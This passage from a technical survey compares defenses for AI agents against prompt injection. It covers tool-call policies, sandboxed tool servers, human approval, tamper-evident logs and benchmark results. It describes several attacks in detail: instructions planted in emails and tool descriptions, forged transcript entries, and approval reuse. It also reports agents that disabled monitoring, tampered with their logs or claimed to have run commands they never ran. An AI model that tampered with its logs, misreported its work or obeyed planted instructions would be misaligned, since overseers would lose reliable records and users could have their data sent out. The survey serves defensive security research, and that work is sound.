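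Giving the judge untrusted content only as restricted data, such as a date or an amount, would reduce the attacker's influence but not eliminate it. An attacker can influence any judge that has to understand untrusted text to decide. The judge is still in a better position than the agent, since it has no tools and answers only one narrow question. Fixed rules should handle any effect that would be disastrous to release.

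### Checks that know the tools

Several other systems decide what may pass at a point where it is clearer what an agent's action means. Progent and CaMeL check tool calls, and AgentBound puts a separate boundary around each group of tools.

#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a module between the agent and its tools. The module enforces a policy, which is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's task and proposes updates as the agent gets more information.

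In their running example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to include sending a summary of recent emails over Slack, a messaging service, so the policy model proposes allowing three more tools. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, a policy update allows messages only to that name. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

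An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, compares each proposed policy with the current one. The new policy takes effect automatically if it allows only calls that the current one already allows; otherwise it needs approval. In the example, the three extra tools need approval, but the limit on Slack messages doesn't. If the planted instruction leads the policy model to propose allowing outgoing email, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can reject it.

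This answers an objection in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which criticizes an earlier version because its updates relied on a language model to filter out malicious instructions, even though an attacker had to defeat two separate prompts. With the solver, a deceived model can't silently widen the policy. But the guarantee depends on the approver, and one of the settings Shi and colleagues support approves every expansion automatically.

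Progent identifies the role of each argument, so a rule can treat a message's recipient differently from its text. But this works only if every effect goes through a declared tool and each tool does only what its name and arguments indicate. The approach is well suited to an email assistant but poorly suited to the repair job, where the agent writes and runs its own scripts.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, CaMeL's privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a program in restricted Python. A second, quarantined model extracts values from the untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan and makes all the tool calls.

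The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. Suppose the plan is to look up a colleague's address in an email and send her the meeting notes. An instruction planted in the email can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, an attack that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses as an example. The policy can then refuse the call because the attacker isn't a permitted reader of the notes.

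An ordinary sandbox can't make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible email. CaMeL also has better information than Kairos about where a value came from, because its interpreter follows each value through the plan instead of having to recognize it by its text.

CaMeL requires the operator to replace the agent's framework, and the plan must be written before the work starts. This is difficult in the repair job, where nobody knows which file to edit until the test has failed, and the edit depends on the package's documentation. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on open-ended tasks for this reason. The interpreter also becomes trusted code. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that Python's dynamic types, exceptions and ability to inspect itself make it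 hard to prove anything about a plan before running it, and recommends a simpler language designed for the purpose.

#### AgentBound

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) limits what MCP servers can do. These programs offer tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and often run with all the user's permissions. AgentBound gives each server a manifest, modeled on the permission lists of Android apps, that declares general capabilities such as "read files" or "connect to the network". When the agent starts, the user fills in the specifics, such as a directory or a web address. AgentBound then runs the server in its own container with only those permissions. The server needs no changes, but the agent has to read the manifest, ask the user for consent and start the server in its container.

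Suppose one server reads the project and another fetches documentation. A poisoned tool description contains instructions to empty every file the agent reads and send the contents to an outside website. Both steps fail because the file server has read-only access to the code and the fetch server can contact only the documentation site. A monitor around the whole agent can enforce the same limits, but it has to grant the agent everything that any tool needs. AgentBound can instead give network access to one tool and deny it to another.

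AgentBound depends on the agent reaching the outside only through these servers, which isn't true of an agent with its own shell. The manifests also have to be correct. Bühler and colleagues generated them with language models, and the developers who responded accepted 80.9% without changes. The network limits start only after the container has installed the server's package, and they work on IP addresses, so they can't distinguish between sites that share one. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound can't prevent misuse within the permissions a user has granted.

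| System | What it knows that a boundary monitor does not | What it has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progent | The tool and the role of each argument | Every effect is a declared tool call, and the approver judges expansions well |
| CaMeL | The origin and permitted readers of each value in the plan | The planner can write the plan in advance, and every effect goes through the interpreter |
| AgentBound | Which tool server makes a request | The agent has no other way out, and the manifests are correct |

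For a coding agent with a shell, a boundary monitor has to come first, because the other systems' assumptions don't hold without it.

### Human approval

Most of these designs eventually involve a person. In Kairos a person can be the judge, in Progent a person can approve expansions, and AgentBound prompts the user for permissions at the start.

Telling a model to ask for approval isn't enough. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action and had them judge 150 cases five times each. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations (349 of 447 readable decisions). One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval and permitted all of them. Jing wrote the test cases and asked the models for verdicts instead of running them as agents, so the exact rate may differ in real use.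 The result still supports putting the approval step outside the model.

The approval also has to cover exactly what will run. In Jing's system, a policy gate issues approvals. The first version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval, replace the prepared file and run the replacement. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to use an approval twice. Jing fixed both faults by tying each approval to a hash of the exact bytes and making it valid only once. The same faults could occur when a person gives the approval.

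The harder problem is the number of requests. Shi and colleagues argue that a user who has to approve every tool call loses the benefit of having an agent. People may also stop reading requests when they get many similar ones and nearly all are harmless. Even with Tracekit Box's limit of 30 new connection requests a minute, a person could have an average of only two seconds to review each one.

Progent and Kairos both reduce the number, though their figures measure different things. On AgentDojo, 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval. Kairos's policy released 83% of the effects in ordinary runs without the judge, leaving 17%. At that rate, a long job that produced 200 effects would send 34 to the judge. A person might get fewer requests, since Kairos can put several held effects into one decision. But real jobs could produce many more effects, because AgentDojo counts simulated tool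 calls, while a deployed monitor receives individual file operations.

Neither figure measures how well people decide. Hempel and colleagues ran their tests without human reviewers, and Jing leaves human decisions out of the experiment and notes that people can be persuaded too. A person is therefore not automatically a safer judge than a model, particularly late in a long session.

Kairos makes this worse because each release applies to only one effect. The values in it stay untrusted, so the next effect that uses the same address goes back to the judge. Hempel and colleagues suggest letting one release cover later effects with the same destination and source. This would mean fewer interruptions, but each release would grant a broader permission. It also requires a reliable way to establish that two values share a source, which text matching can't provide.

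## The log and what it proves

Some decisions about what to let through will be wrong, and investigators will then have to find out what the agent sent and changed. How much they can rely on the log depends first on who wrote it.

### Who writes the log

Coding agents already keep a transcript of each session, including the user's messages, the model's output, and the tool calls and their results. In an operating system, the kernel writes the audit trail, and the program under audit cannot change it. Li and colleagues found that coding agents lack this separation because the agent's own process writes the transcript to files that the agent's tools can modify.

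In tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, two of the three agents could rewrite their own transcripts in the mode that skips permission checks. The third could not, but only for an incidental reason, since it does not protect the file either. When resuming a saved session that contained a forged entry, each agent treated the entry as a real message from the user in all eight of its runs. Codex CLI can also have a second model review the agent's actions, but it stores the verdict in a file that the agent can write to.

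An auditor therefore cannot use a transcript as the only evidence. If the agent in the repair job had contacted the address in the installation notes but the transcript did not mention it, the auditor could not tell an edited transcript from an honest one. Abdollahi and colleagues cite audits of real incidents in which some agents disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. The transcript is still worth keeping because it is often the only account of why the agent did something, and an auditor can compare it with a log recorded outside the agent.

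*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed format for messages, tool calls and the model's reasoning, which would help auditors who deal with agents from several vendors. But a signature only shows that a file has not changed since somebody signed it. If the agent's process supplied the contents, they may have been false before anyone signed them. In the boundary designs, the enforcement core instead writes the log from what it handles itself, and the agent has no access to the file.

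### Building a tamper-evident log

A log outside the agent still sits on a computer that somebody administers. A tamper-evident log does not prevent that person from changing it, but lets others detect the change. Suppose the core has written three records of the repair job:

- r₁: connection to the package registry, allowed
- r₂: connection to the address in the installation notes, refused
- r₃: write to project/dates.py, allowed

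Someone now wants to hide the attack by removing r₂. In an ordinary text file, they delete one line and leave no trace.

#### Hash chain

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

h₀ = a fixed starting value
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a 32-byte digest, and ‖ joins the two parts end to end. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so h₃ identifies all three records and their order. An auditor who received h₃ yesterday can recompute the chain today and will get a different value if anyone has changed, removed or swapped a record.

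But someone who controls the file can remove r₂ and compute a new chain over r₁ and r₃. The new chain is as consistent as the old one, so the auditor can detect the change only with an earlier hash kept where the attacker could not reach it. Checking a single record also requires reading the whole chain up to that point, which is slow for a long log and reveals every record along the way.

#### Merkle tree

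A Merkle tree solves the second problem by combining hashes in pairs. For the three records, the usual construction is:

aᵢ = H(0 ‖ rᵢ) for each record
b = H(1 ‖ a₁ ‖ a₂)
root = H(1 ‖ b ‖ a₃)

(The leading 0 or 1 is a single byte that prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record.)

To show that r₂ is in the log, the log's keeper gives the auditor r₂ and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes a₁ and a₃. The auditor computes a₂ from r₂, then b, then the root, and checks that it matches the root they already have. The auditor never receives r₁ or r₃, and the proof grows only with the logarithm of the log's length. For 10,000 records it takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes, or 448 bytes, the size Zhang reports for PunkGo.

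Zhang acknowledges that someone with administrator rights could still halt PunkGo's kernel, edit the stored records and rebuild the tree. PunkGo can export its roots for comparison elsewhere, but it has no mechanism yet for comparing them.

#### Signatures

A signer can digitally sign each record and the root. The signed root and the number of records it covers form a checkpoint. Someone without the signer's private key can still remove r₂, but cannot produce a valid checkpoint for the remaining records.

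Whoever has the key can redo earlier entries. They can also keep two versions of the log, one with r₂ and one without, and show each to a different auditor. In a method by Schneier and Kelsey, the logger keeps replacing its key and erasing the old one, so someone who later steals the key cannot redo earlier entries. This does not protect against a dishonest operator, who can keep the old keys. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another evidence system for agents, lists the method as a predecessor, along with Certificate Transparency, a public log of website certificates.

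#### Witnesses and anchoring

A witness is a separate party with its own machine and key. It stores the last checkpoint it received and countersigns a new one only when given proof that the new log extends the old one.

Suppose the witness has countersigned the checkpoint for r₁ and r₂, whose root is b. When the signer adds r₃, it sends the witness the new root and a₃. The witness computes H(1 ‖ b ‖ a₃) and checks that the result equals the new root. If somebody has removed r₂ in the meantime, the signer cannot find any value that makes the equation hold, even with the right key. An honest witness will not countersign two conflicting versions of the log, so the signer cannot pass off a conflicting version to an auditor who insists on the countersignature.

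The auditor needs the latest checkpoint, because an older one is still valid but would not show later records. The witness also does not protect records it has not yet covered, and it cannot verify that a record was true when the signer signed it.

Anchoring replaces the witness with an append-only service that stores the digests but usually does not compare them, so the auditor has to. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also lists timestamping services, transparency logs and ledgers with restricted membership, and warns that a log within the operator's trust domain still requires people to trust the operator. A draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, requires the agent's operator to issue the records and an independent custodian to log them.

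### Recording before acting

It is better for the core to record a connection before opening it than after. If the core crashes between the two steps, the log will contain a connection that may never have opened, but the auditor can find that entry and investigate. If the core had opened the connection first, the same crash would leave no record of it.

In Ghosh's Tracekit Box, the signer signs a decision before each mediated action and tries to add a completion afterwards. A decision without a completion means the outcome is uncertain. The signer also signs observations, which describe events that need no separate decision, such as the use of a credential on a connection it has already allowed.

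The core also needs rules for the times when it cannot write a record. Ghosh argues that a silent loss is worse than having promised no record at all, because a reader cannot distinguish "did not happen" from "was not recorded". Tracekit Box fails closed in most cases:

| What goes wrong | What Tracekit Box does |
| --- | --- |
| No signer is available at the start | Does not start, unless the operator explicitly chooses to run without records |
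| The signer stops answering | Refuses every later command, connection and file write |
| It cannot save an essential observation | Stops the virtual machine and adds a gap record that counts the loss |
| The signer rejects the record of a person's approval | Refuses the connection, stops the virtual machine and adds a gap record |
| It cannot save a completion | Counts it in a gap record and continues |
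| It refuses more than 20 connections a second by its own rules | Records a summary that counts the rest |
| The program on the host crashes | Leaves the run open and will not apply the agent's changes or export the log |

Essential observations include credential uses, blocked leaks, calls to the model, and approvals that a person rejected or let expire.

The rule of recording first applies fully only to decisions and approvals. Most observations go into a queue that can hold 4,096, so a credential may reach its destination before its record is lost. The damage is limited because the decision about the connection was logged separately, so the log still contains the destination.

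Tracekit Box's response to a crash also has a drawback, because it blocks export of the log when an auditor is especially likely to want it. Ghosh's reason for blocking the export is that the program can no longer guarantee that the record is reliable.

### Who could forge a record in Tracekit Box

Tracekit, the separate project that supplies the signer and the log format, combines most of these techniques. It signs every record, links each job's records in a hash chain, places them in a Merkle tree and signs checkpoints. At the end of a job, the operator exports a bundle and a trust file, and anyone with both can check the bundle offline.

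The verifier checks that:

- the bundle contains exactly the files it lists
- the checkpoint's signature is valid, along with any countersignatures the auditor requires
- every record has a valid signature
- the job's hash chain has no breaks
- the first and last records are in the Merkle tree.

The auditor does not have to look up the intermediate records, because the hash chain ties them to the last one. Ghosh's published demonstration contains 102 signed records and passes all the checks. No witness countersigned it, and the auditor's settings did not require a witness.

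For each observation, the bundle contains the size and a salted hash of the content. An outsider can confirm that the signer recorded something at that point in the run, but cannot read the content from the bundle.

What a successful check is worth depends on who can use the signing key:

| Deployment | Who could forge a record |
| --- | --- |
| The signer runs under the same user account as Tracekit Box | Any program of that user on the host, though not the agent in its virtual machine |
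| The signer has its own account on the same host | The host's administrator, or anyone who controls the signer's account |
| The same, with a witness on another host | The same people, but the witness would catch a rewrite of anything it has countersigned |
| An automated job on GitHub | The job itself; the check shows only that the bundle has not changed since the job ended |

Without a witness, the check does not prove that nobody changed a record after signing, though Ghosh writes that it does in all these deployments. Anyone who can use the key can sign a replacement record and a new checkpoint, and an auditor who has no older checkpoint will accept both. All of Ghosh's published bundles come from development signers, and Ghosh notes that the bundles do not show whose machine produced them.

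A developer who only wants to check on their own agent can reasonably use a separate account for the signer. A customer who doesn't trust the developer also needs the witness. Even then, the developer could sign a plausible log of a job that never ran, and the witness would countersign it like any other log.

### Airlock's ledger

Abdollahi and colleagues address this problem by tying Airlock's log to hardware attestation, which identifies the software that the supervisor's virtual machine started with. A service in that machine, the agent ledger, keeps four kinds of record:

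| Kind | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Policies | Each file or network policy that the supervisor's side loads, with its hash |
| File decisions | The agent's file requests and the verdicts on them |
| Connections | Each new connection that the agent's sandbox opens, with its destination |
| Egress | Each connection and name lookup that leaves the supervisor's virtual machine |

An auditor can use the policy records to check a decision against the rules in force when it was made. The connection records cover what the sandbox requested, and the egress records cover what left the device. The two sets overlap on purpose, and a mismatch between them would point to a fault in the supervisor.

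The ledger records every file creation, renaming and deletion, but to save space it summarizes reads and writes in one record per open file. It keeps only metadata about network operations, and nothing about incoming traffic. After the repair job, the log would show that the agent contacted the package registry, but not the installation notes that the registry returned. An auditor looking for the planted instruction would have to get those notes elsewhere.

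#### Anchoring and waiting

The ledger chains its records by hash and groups them into windows, which last two seconds by default. For each window, it writes one entry to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only Microsoft service outside the device, and keeps the signed receipt. The entry holds the window's Merkle root, the latest hash in the chain, the range of record numbers, as many of the records as fit into 8 KiB, and a count of those that did not fit. When nothing happens, the ledger writes a heartbeat record every ten seconds so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

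For a new HTTPS (encrypted web) connection, the ledger closes the current window immediately, and the supervisor's side opens the connection only after the external service has accepted the entry. This adds a short delay, but a connection can't be undone, so its record has to be safe first.

File requests do not wait, which is reasonable because they stay between the two virtual machines. Plain HTTP requests and name lookups do not wait either, which is harder to defend because they can carry data out and cannot be undone. The wait also does not apply to what the agent sends over a connection that is already open.

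#### The link to attestation

The external service accepts entries only from the holder of a private key, K. This shows which key was used, but not which software used it. The supervisor's virtual machine therefore puts two hashes into its attestation token when it starts, one of K's certificate and one of an identifier for that start-up. The token becomes the first record of the log, and every entry identifies the same start-up.

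If a forger copies a genuine token to the head of an invented log, the auditor will notice that the entries below it either are signed with a different key or name a different start-up. If everything matches, the auditor knows that a machine that started with the measured software wrote the log.

#### After the supervisor falls

Suppose an attacker later takes over the supervisor's virtual machine and obtains the local records and K. The attacker can add entries to the external service but cannot change or remove old ones. If the attacker edits the local records, they no longer match their anchored roots. If the attacker deletes them, the service still has every record that fit into its entry, and the counts for the rest.

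The anchored history may thus contain only part of a busy window. The attacker can also suppress records from the last few seconds before the takeover, which the ledger had not yet anchored. These can include file accesses, plain HTTP requests and name lookups, but not new HTTPS connections.

Everything the ledger writes after the takeover is worthless as evidence, because the attacker controls the software that produces it. The log does not mark when the takeover happened, and the attacker can keep sending heartbeats, so an investigator needs other evidence to decide where the reliable part ends. The investigator also has to trust that the external service is append-only, and needs a genuine, current copy of the log.

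### A second key for the operator

Dobrin and Chmiel also prepare for a compromised monitor, but they use a second key. Their kernel signs each log entry, and the chain of entries carries another signature under an operator key that the kernel does not hold. The operator creates this key elsewhere, such as on a hardware token, and gives the kernel only the public half. An attacker who takes over the kernel can sign entries with the kernel's key but cannot produce a chain that verifies under the operator's key. In one of their own tests, an attacker with only one of the keys could not forge a signed root that the outside verifier would accept.

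The value of this signature depends on what the operator checks before signing. If the operator's device signs whatever the kernel submits, a compromised kernel can still get false entries signed. Dobrin and Chmiel answer that anyone who has the policy and the request can recompute the correct decision, and so could detect a kernel that had begun to allow everything. This works for fixed rules if the auditor can get each request in full, but not for a language model judge, which may decide the same case differently the next time.

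The operator key protects the operator against a compromised kernel, but it gives an outside auditor little protection against the operator, who may control both keys. Dobrin and Chmiel concede that their design cannot stop an operator from misusing the key, and they plan schemes that require several parties. A witness or an external ledger is the better choice for an outside auditor.

Their log also has to record every allowed action, but it doesn't have to record refusals. A log without refusals would omit r₂, the refused connection, which is the best sign in the repair job that somebody attacked the agent. Tracekit Box and Airlock both record refusals.

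### Integrity, completeness and meaning

In Ghosh's demonstration, the verifier prints "Integrity: VERIFIED". This means that the records have not changed, a guarantee that depends on who holds the keys. It does not mean that the log contains everything the agent did or that the agent did its job properly, though a reader could easily take it that way.

#### Completeness

Hashes and signatures cannot make a log complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Its design protects events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that every event does. Numbering records consecutively can reveal a missing record, but not an event that never got a number.

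Only the isolation boundary can make the log complete. A signer can only sign what reaches it, as Ghosh points out, so Tracekit Box puts the agent in a virtual machine whose exits all lead to the signer. The log does not cover what happens inside the virtual machine, but if the boundary holds, it accounts for every effect that leaves through a mediated channel, except for any losses counted in its gap records.

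Tracekit Box does not record the agent's test run in the repair job, so if the agent's closing message says that all the tests now pass, the developer cannot use the log to check that claim. Li and colleagues note that an agent can claim to have run a command it never ran, a case ordinary operating systems do not have to handle. The developer can get better evidence by running the tests from the host as a separate command, for which Tracekit Box records a decision and an exit status. A fresh virtual machine is best for this, because the agent might control the helper that reports the result in the old one.

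Tracekit Box helps the reader a little by labeling observations as trusted if they are its own statements, such as its settings and a person's approvals, and as untrusted if it derived them from the agent's input. A valid signature on an untrusted observation shows what Tracekit Box recorded, but the agent may have chosen some of the details.

#### Meaning

The record r₃ includes the file's path and a hash of its new content. An auditor with a copy of the file can confirm exactly which text the signer approved. Someone has to read the code to judge whether that text repairs the fault or contains a planted line. Ghosh states that a verified bundle does not prove that the job was correct or benign.

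The log doesn't record why the agent acted, either. Li and colleagues want future logs to link each action to whatever prompted it, which would help an investigator find the document that led to a harmful action. The order of events narrows the search, because only text that arrived before an action can have influenced it. Kairos helps more with this than the other systems, because it keeps all channels in one sequence and logs the model's decrypted traffic. But even with the model's full input, an investigator can only infer which sentence prompted the action.

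### What a replay would need

An investigator might want to run the job again and watch what happens. The logs of Airlock and Tracekit Box do not contain enough for that. A faithful replay of the repair job would need:

- the starting state, including the virtual machine's image, the project, and the exact versions of the agent and its tools
- everything that came in from outside, such as the package, its documentation and the replies of web services
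- the model's responses, word for word
- other inputs that vary between runs, such as the time, random numbers and the order in which parallel processes ran.

The investigator cannot recover the model's original responses by asking it again. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the same model weights can produce different outputs on the same inputs, partly because the software picks each next word with some randomness. The provider may also have changed the model since. A replay therefore has to feed the recorded responses to the agent's software. This shows what the agent's commands did, but not whether the model would choose them again.

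The replay also has to run without a connection to the outside, or it would repeat the original effects. If the agent sends a request it did not send the first time, there is no recorded reply, and the replay has to stop.

Of the systems in this report, Kairos comes closest to having the necessary material, because its events include the content that crossed the boundary and its proxy keeps the exchanges with the model. It would still lack the varying inputs inside the virtual machine.

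Replaying only the monitor's decisions is much easier than reproducing the agent's behavior. An auditor needs the policy, the events and whatever state the rules depend on, and fixed rules will produce the same decisions as before. This can show that the monitor followed its policy.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 19 places a similar duty on providers. Repairing software does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk. An amendment has postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026, the date Zhang gives. According to The National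 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The IETF draft maps its records to Articles 12 and 19, but neither Article 12 nor Article 26 mentions hash chains, witnesses or any other form of tamper evidence, so an operator could keep the required logs and still be the only one able to vouch for them.

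## How the designs are tested

An operator who only keeps logs learns of a failure after it happens. Tests can find some failures earlier, but testing one claim about a design gives little evidence for another. For example, a monitor can perform well in a simulation and still leave the agent a way around it, and closing every way around it doesn't ensure that anyone can follow the log.

### Does every effect pass the core?

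#### Tracekit Box's tests

Ghosh tested the complete Tracekit Box system with a real microVM, a real signer and public package registries. The tests run again on a hosted machine whenever the code changes. There are 13 checks:

| Area | Checks | What they confirm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands | 4 | A permitted command runs, two stuck commands stop when the user interrupts them, and the signer refuses a command that would shut the signer down |
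| Project copy | 1 | The virtual machine receives the project's files but not its version history or a credential file |
| Network | 4 | The virtual machine lists no outside network interface, a package from an allowed registry installs, an unlisted site fails if nobody approves it, and a cloud provider's metadata address fails in every case |
| Credentials | 2 | The real key reaches its permitted host in the right header, and the proxy blocks the placeholder in any other header |
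| Changes and record | 2 | Edits show up in the patch, and the exported log passes the verifier after someone applies the patch |

All 13 passed. So did a separate test that Tracekit Box refuses to start without a signer.

These checks are good evidence that the ordinary paths work as designed and that later changes haven't broken them. They are weaker evidence for complete mediation, which is a claim about all paths, including those nobody thought to test. Each check also uses only one example, and Ghosh leaves the many ways to write a forbidden address or encode a key to smaller tests of individual functions.

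The fuzz tests cover far more inputs. Each of the 15 targets checks a property that must hold for every input, which is more demanding than checking that the program doesn't crash. One property is that when Tracekit Box accepts a patch, Git finds no file in it that Tracekit Box missed. Another is that an encrypted connection names only the requested server, even when the same bytes are read in three different ways. Checking these properties can catch the kind of mismatch between two programs that caused some of the nine faults.

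Eight of those faults came from the campaign in which Ghosh wrote the targets. A later routine run found the ninth, so more may remain. Reviewers also checked the code before its release, in rounds that Ghosh describes as independent. They found the same kind of problem, in which hostile input made a channel do something other than what the log recorded. The last round of checks found three guarantees that no test covered, and Ghosh added tests for them.

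All of this evidence comes from the developer. Ghosh acknowledges that nobody has yet put a capable agent into Tracekit Box and told it to escape. Such an agent could look for attacks that the scripted checks miss, since those repeat attacks their author already knows. If the agent failed to escape, Anderson would still call the system's security unknown, but the developer would learn a great deal if it succeeded.

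#### Airlock's security argument

Abdollahi and colleagues argue from Airlock's design that its containment holds. They consider how a hostile host and a hostile agent's machine could get around the supervisor by sharing memory, altering requests, forging signals or loosening the policy, and argue that the firmware's restrictions prevent each of these.

An attacker who controls the agent's machine can still send the supervisor any request, so the supervisor checks each one as if the attacker had sent it. For example, the file server resolves each path inside the directory it exports and doesn't follow links that lead outside that directory.

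An argument of this kind can cover attacks that nobody has tried, which a list of checks can't do. Its weak point is the assumption that the trusted components handle hostile requests correctly. Tracekit Box's design made the same assumption about its proxy, and the fuzz tests found six faults in it. Reasoning about the design would probably have missed these faults, because they were in how the code read particular inputs. Abdollahi and colleagues' emulator runs did not test the assumption, because nobody attacked the system.

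The two approaches could support each other in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases that cover containment and monitoring. For a system like Airlock, the security argument could provide the structure. Its premises would then need evidence from fuzz tests, outside reviews and attacks by capable agents.

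### Does the core release the right effects?

#### Three benchmarks

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos's decisions on three benchmarks for indirect prompt injection. All three plant an attacker's goal in something the agent reads during an ordinary task.

- **AgentDojo** has 97 tasks in four sets of simulated applications and 629 attack cases. Hempel and colleagues used one standard form of planted instruction for all of them.
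- **AgentDyn** has 60 open-ended tasks in three domains and 560 attack cases. The agent discovers what it has to do as it works, so nobody can list the legitimate actions in advance.
- **AutoDojo** has 389 attack cases from three of AgentDojo's four application sets. Its attacker is adaptive: a language model rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get it past the defense.

The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, and utility under attack is the share of user tasks it completes in the attack cases.

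#### Results on AgentDojo

The results below are percentages from tests with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The detector is a separate model that looks for planted instructions in tool outputs.

| Defense | Attack success | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.0 | 82.7 | 59.8 | 43.8 |
| Detector | 9.5 | 40.1 | 24.0 | 36.3 |
| Repeating the user's task | 44.6 | 87.6 | 63.7 | 48.5 |
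| Marking untrusted text | 49.2 | 81.7 | 54.2 | 41.5 |
| Progent | 11.5 | 78.2 | 57.6 | 69.2 |
| CaMeL | 0.2 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 37.9 |
| Kairos | 2.7 | 85.1 | 69.5 | 82.8 |

Kairos stopped most of the attacks without making the agent less useful. Its benign utility was 2.4 percentage points higher than the undefended agent's, but this means little because each of the 97 tasks counts for about one point. The gain in utility under attack was larger. An agent that follows a planted instruction often abandons the user's task, and it sometimes returns to that task after Kairos notifies it that an effect was refused.

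CaMeL let almost no attacks through but completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. The low completion rate is partly due to the test conditions. Hempel and colleagues ran every defense without a person, so actions that a user might have approved stayed blocked. For example, nobody was there to approve Progent's requests to widen its policy. Kairos used a language model to settle doubtful cases, so the lack of a person affected it less.

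The ranking was similar with two open models as agents. With Qwen3.6-35B, Kairos cut attack success from 28.3% to 1.3%, and benign utility fell from 87.0% to 84.6%. Progent came closer to Kairos here, with 5.4% attack success and 82.1% benign utility. With Llama-3.3-70B, Kairos cut attack success from 32.3% to 2.4%, but this agent completed only about 30% of the ordinary tasks even without a defense.

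#### The combined score

The last column combines two of the others:

combined score = benign utility × (1 − attack success rate)

For Kairos this gives 0.851 × (1 − 0.027) = 0.828, or 82.8%. For Progent it gives 0.782 × (1 − 0.115) = 0.692. A defense scores zero if it blocks everything or lets every attack succeed.

The score is convenient for ranking defenses but a poor guide to choosing one. The undefended agent gets 43.8 and CaMeL gets 37.9, so an operator choosing by score would prefer an agent that attackers hijack in nearly half of cases to one that they hijack in 1 case out of 500. That may be sensible if the agent sorts newsletters, but not if it can move money, because one successful attack could cost more than many failed tasks. An operator should look at the two rates separately and decide how much harm each kind of failure would do.

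#### The strict version

Hempel and colleagues also ran Kairos in a strict version that refuses every effect the policy would otherwise defer. Attack success stayed the same, apart from differences small enough to be chance. Benign utility fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, and utility under attack from 69.5% to 34.7%. The fixed policy therefore provided nearly all of the security in this test, and the judge restored the usefulness that the policy alone would have cost. (The strict version's combined score can't exceed 42.7, so it too falls below the undefended agent.)

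Without an attack, the judge released all but one of the effects that the policy deferred to it. Under attack, the policy released 72% of effects by itself, down from 83%, and deferred more to the judge, which refused more than half of the effects it received.

The strict version leaves out both deferral and the judge, so comparing Kairos with it doesn't show how much waiting itself helps. A judge that had to decide on each effect immediately might have restored much of the same usefulness. Waiting should help most against attacks made of steps that each look legitimate, such as Eve's pre-commit hook. Hempel and colleagues note that no existing benchmark contains such attacks.

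They also varied the sizes of the agent and the judge, though only on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The smallest agent had the lowest combined score with each of the three judges. Judge size had a less consistent effect. The smallest judge lowered the score by more than 10 points with two of the agents but gave the best result with the third. A medium-sized judge did about as well as the largest.

#### Open-ended tasks and an adaptive attacker

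Hempel and colleagues ran only Kairos on the other two benchmarks, AgentDyn and AutoDojo, and took the remaining figures from the benchmarks' own publications. To keep the results comparable, they used the same agents as those publications, GPT-4o for AgentDyn and GPT-4o-mini for AutoDojo. Both models are much older than the agents people use in late 2026.

| Defense | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: score | AutoDojo: attack success | AutoDojo: benign utility | AutoDojo: score |
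| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.8 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 52.4 | 66.7 | 31.7 |
| Detector | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 47.4 | 40.1 |
| Repeating the user's task | 31.2 | 63.3 | 43.6 | 36.3 | 59.6 | 38.0 |
| Marking untrusted text | 27.6 | 55.0 | 39.8 | 46.8 | 59.6 | 31.7 |
| Progent | 1.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 63.2 | 58.3 |
| Kairos | 1.7 | 51.7 | 50.8 | 8.8 | 65.3 | 59.6 |

The defenses differ most clearly on AgentDyn. Progent and the detector stopped nearly all attacks, but they also blocked nearly all legitimate work. Kairos matched Progent's low attack success rate while keeping benign utility close to the undefended agent's.

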